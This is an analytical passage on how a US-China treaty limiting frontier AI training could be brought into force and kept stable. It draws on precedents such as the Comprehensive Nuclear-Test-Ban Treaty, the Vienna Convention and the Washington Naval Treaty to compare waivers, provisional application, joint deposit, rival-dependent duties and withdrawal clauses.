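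The thirteenth conference took place in September 2023. The next opened in New York on 26 September 2025, according to CTBTO's *Rapport de la Conférence* (2025). Papua New Guinea ratified the treaty between the two conferences, but it is not one of the 44 required states.

CTBTO's *Draft Final Declaration* (2025) for that conference contains fifteen measures, including regional seminars, legal assistance, and a contact list of countries willing to help promote ratification. It merely encourages the remaining Annex 2 states to share information, voluntarily, about their steps towards joining. The draft also expresses regret that these states have made no further progress for many years.

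Koplow points out that the conferences cannot change the entry requirements or adopt other binding measures. Governments cannot use the treaty's amendment procedure either, because it applies only once the treaty is in force. He therefore proposes a second treaty, an "Implementing Agreement", which would reuse most of the test ban's text and let each state waive the list of required ratifiers for itself.

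The model for Koplow's proposal is the 1994 agreement on the Law of the Sea Convention. Dozens of states had ratified the convention by then, but it was not yet in force, and industrialised countries objected to its rules on deep-sea mining. The new agreement changed those rules and brought in many of the objectors, but the United States has still not joined. Koplow admits that his proposal is cumbersome. Drafters of an AI treaty could avoid the problem by including a waiver from the beginning.

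### Provisional application

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows states to apply a treaty provisionally if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. Unless they arrange otherwise, a state can stop applying the treaty by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. The convention's drafters first called this provisional "entry into force" and later changed the term to "application", according to the United Nations' *Procedural History of Article 25 of the Vienna Convention*.

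States can apply a treaty provisionally while they wait for the last ratifications, as they did with the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. That treaty, signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons, and it required ratification by all 22 signatories. The Soviet Union then broke up, and its successors had to divide the Soviet quotas and ratify the treaty themselves. Governments began to apply the treaty provisionally in July 1992, and inspectors started work. The last ratifications followed that autumn, and the treaty fully entered into force in November.

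Supporters of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) have several times proposed applying it provisionally, before it formally enters into force. After a conference in Vienna in 2003, the Acronym Institute called for "a more formal legal basis" for doing so. *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice* (Johnson, 2013) considers provisional application as a fallback. *CTBT At Fourteen* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2010) quotes a suggestion that ratification by the United States and China could trigger provisional application, including inspections.

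Some parts of the test ban treaty already apply provisionally in practice, although its signatories deliberately avoided the term "provisional application". The preparatory commission runs the monitoring network but cannot order inspections. Its budgets from 1997 to 2025 came to about $3.1 billion, by the CTBTO's figures, so states have been willing to pay for a treaty that is not in force. But Koplow notes that 42 states had never paid their dues by 2007, and that Iran stopped sending data from its stations that year. Some experts opposed provisional application because they feared that states outside the treaty could use it as an excuse for further delay.

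The easiest parts of an AI treaty to apply before it enters into force would be chip registers and inspector training. The United States and China could also agree to start applying the limits on AI training provisionally on the same day. Each would keep much of its protection against being bound alone, since it could quickly stop applying the limits if the other did.

Provisional application helps only when a willing government is late to ratify, and it cannot bind one that has refused. An American president could probably apply only the parts of the treaty that existing law allowed, and a cap on private companies' training runs would almost certainly need new legislation.

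Governments may also hesitate to apply an AI treaty provisionally because of Russia's experience with the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy. Russia signed it in 1994 and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal still ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. A state that accepted an AI treaty provisionally would want to know which claims others could bring against it.

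### Depositing together

Two governments can also finish their domestic procedures, keep the signed documents, and deposit them on the same day. This requires no special clause. Even under Miotti's draft, which any two ratifications would bring into force, a joint deposit by the United States and China would bind both at the same moment. The three South American countries acted together in 1994, and the United States and China submitted their Paris Agreement ratifications together in 2016.

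In April 2026 Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, called for a way for China, Russia and the United States to ratify the treaty together, AP reported. He said it would "certainly be a powerful step forward". Six other listed states would still have to ratify, but some of them might follow. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation judged in 2010 that American ratification was very likely to bring in China and could spur other states.

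A joint deposit could end the standoff over the test ban, in which each of the three governments waits for the others to ratify. It could help even though none of them would be bound by ratifying alone.

The Senate could write such an arrangement into its own approval. In 1997, a proposed condition on its approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention would have barred the president from depositing the American ratification until Russia had ratified and other requirements were met. Senators removed the condition before approving the convention, and Russia ratified about six months after the United States. A similar condition naming China would protect the United States from being bound before China, even if the AI treaty itself required only a certain number of ratifications.

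The main weakness of a joint deposit is that both governments must be ready at the same time. A new president or a crisis over Taiwan could prevent the deposit after one side had completed its approval. A joint deposit also does not help when a power does not want the treaty. A promise of simultaneous Chinese ratification would probably not have won the 19 votes that the test ban lacked in the Senate in 1999.

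### Duties that depend on a rival

A treaty can enter into force for a state but suspend some of that state's duties until a rival accepts them too. In a close precedent from 1936, Britain, France and the United States agreed to limit the guns on new battleships to 14 inches. The limit would rise to 16 inches if any other party to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 failed to accept it by April 1937. Japan refused, and the United States armed its next battleships with 16-inch guns.

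Tlatelolco has a weaker version of the same idea. If a new nuclear power emerges after the treaty is in force throughout the region, states that never waived the condition about nuclear powers can ask for the treaty to be suspended for them until the new power ratifies the relevant protocol.

An AI treaty could enter into force after twenty ratifications and require all parties to register their chips, but its cap on training would bind the United States and China only once both had joined. If the United States ratified first, it could continue to train large models but would have to declare its data centres while China did not. It would still have most of the assurance that it would not be bound before China.

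The clause should make both powers' duties begin when the second power deposits its ratification. If each power's duties began only once the other was already bound, neither power's duties would ever begin.

Other states could also adopt the same device. If India's duties depended on China's, and Pakistan's on India's, China's departure could release India and then Pakistan. And a treaty in force without its most important limits might look like a success, which would reduce the pressure on the two powers to complete it. States would be worse off if they gained a register of chips but lost the prospect of a real ban.

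### Testing the limits before the treaty

Governments can also postpone the formal treaty and build up to it in stages, as in the hypothetical path that Scher and colleagues set out in Appendix C of their report. The early political commitments include a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Before the agreement takes effect, the United States and China test ways to check how each side uses its chips. Two stages after the agreement cover research on safe superintelligence and its eventual development.

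The United States and the Soviet Union once used this kind of test to bring a stalled treaty into force. In 1974 they signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but it went unratified for years, largely because American officials doubted they could verify Soviet compliance. In 1988 each country's scientists measured an explosion at the other's test site. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

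A staged path addresses the fear of secret cheating, which no entry-into-force clause can remove. It also leaves both powers free until the end, so neither risks being bound alone. Its weakness is that it can be slow. The 1974 treaty took 16 years, and Appendix C gives no dates for its stages. Either government could also stop at a comfortable early stage, with a hotline and some disclosures, and continue to build more powerful systems.

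### When a named state leaves

A named-state condition applies only once, at entry into force. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention (FCDO 1980), a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number required for entry into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The article covers only the number of parties, but a treaty would probably also survive the departure of a named state, because the convention has no rule that ends a treaty automatically in that case.

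Drafters can let one party's withdrawal end a treaty for everyone. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, notice from any one of the five parties ended the treaty for all of them two years later. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended at the end of 1936. This rule protected the other four from being bound without Japan, but it also let Japan end the limits for everyone.

The AI proposals differ on how quickly a state should be able to leave. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends four months for an agreement among China and the NATO states that caps the computing power used in training. His main worry is that an outsider could acquire enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a four-month notice period would let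 members leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

A shorter notice period also helps a power whose rival leaves. If China gave notice and the United States did the same a week later, the United States would be bound alone for only a week under either proposal. The length of the notice period would matter more if China stopped complying as soon as it gave notice. Finke puts the American lead at around seven months. If the United States still had that lead, it could comply through a four-month notice period and remain ahead, but not through a twelve-month one. The Vienna Convention lets states suspend some treaties after a serious breach, so the United States might not have to wait, but it would first have to establish that China had broken the rules.

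Scher and colleagues rely more on their rule that a departing state must give up or disable its chip clusters than on speed. If China complied, it would leave without the means to race, and the United States would have less reason to leave too. But the council, which decides by consensus, must approve who takes control of the chips, and China would presumably still be a member during the notice period. China could therefore block any transfer it disliked. If it also refused to disable the chips, the remaining options would include force against a nuclear power.

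They also mention stronger arrangements. The two powers could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or use chips that stop working unless several states keep renewing their licences. Either would make withdrawal much less useful. But a government might reasonably fear that its rival would use the switch in a dispute unrelated to AI.

Finke's agreement would also expire after five years unless the parties agreed on conditions for relaxing the limits or extended it by two years. An expiry date releases all parties at once, so it does not leave one power bound alone. But AI companies could spend the last year preparing to resume, and a power that wanted to leave would only have to refuse an extension.

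### Which remedies keep the assurance

The table describes a hypothetical case in which the United States has ratified an AI treaty and China has not. The position would be the same if the two countries were reversed.

| Remedy | Could the United States be bound alone? | Effect on a Chinese refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver by each state for itself | Only if it chose to waive | Other willing states can start |
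| Threshold that falls automatically | Yes | The treaty starts without China |
| Provisional application | Only if it agreed, and it could stop by notice | None |
| Joint deposit | No | None, but it helps if China is only waiting |
| Duties that depend on a rival | Not by the limits on training | Other duties can start |
| Staged path | No, because nothing is binding yet | Tests may reduce China's doubts |

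Only the automatically falling threshold gives up the assurance outright. An individual waiver seems the best replacement for it, because it lets other countries begin without exposing either power. Drafters could combine it with protection against a later departure:

1. This treaty enters into force when the United States and China have both deposited their instruments of ratification.
2. Any other state may declare that the treaty applies to it before then, in its relations with states that have made the same declaration.
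3. If the United States or China withdraws, the limits on training cease to bind the other on the day the withdrawal takes effect.

The third paragraph releases only the other power, so neither power could end the treaty for everyone, as Japan could with the naval limits. Smaller states would remain bound and could continue inspections among themselves. Either power could still end the restraint that matters most. To discourage that, the treaty would need withdrawal terms at least as strict as those in the MIRI draft. Those terms would have to apply to the power that left first and not to the one released by its departure. Otherwise, China's withdrawal would cause the United States to lose its chips.
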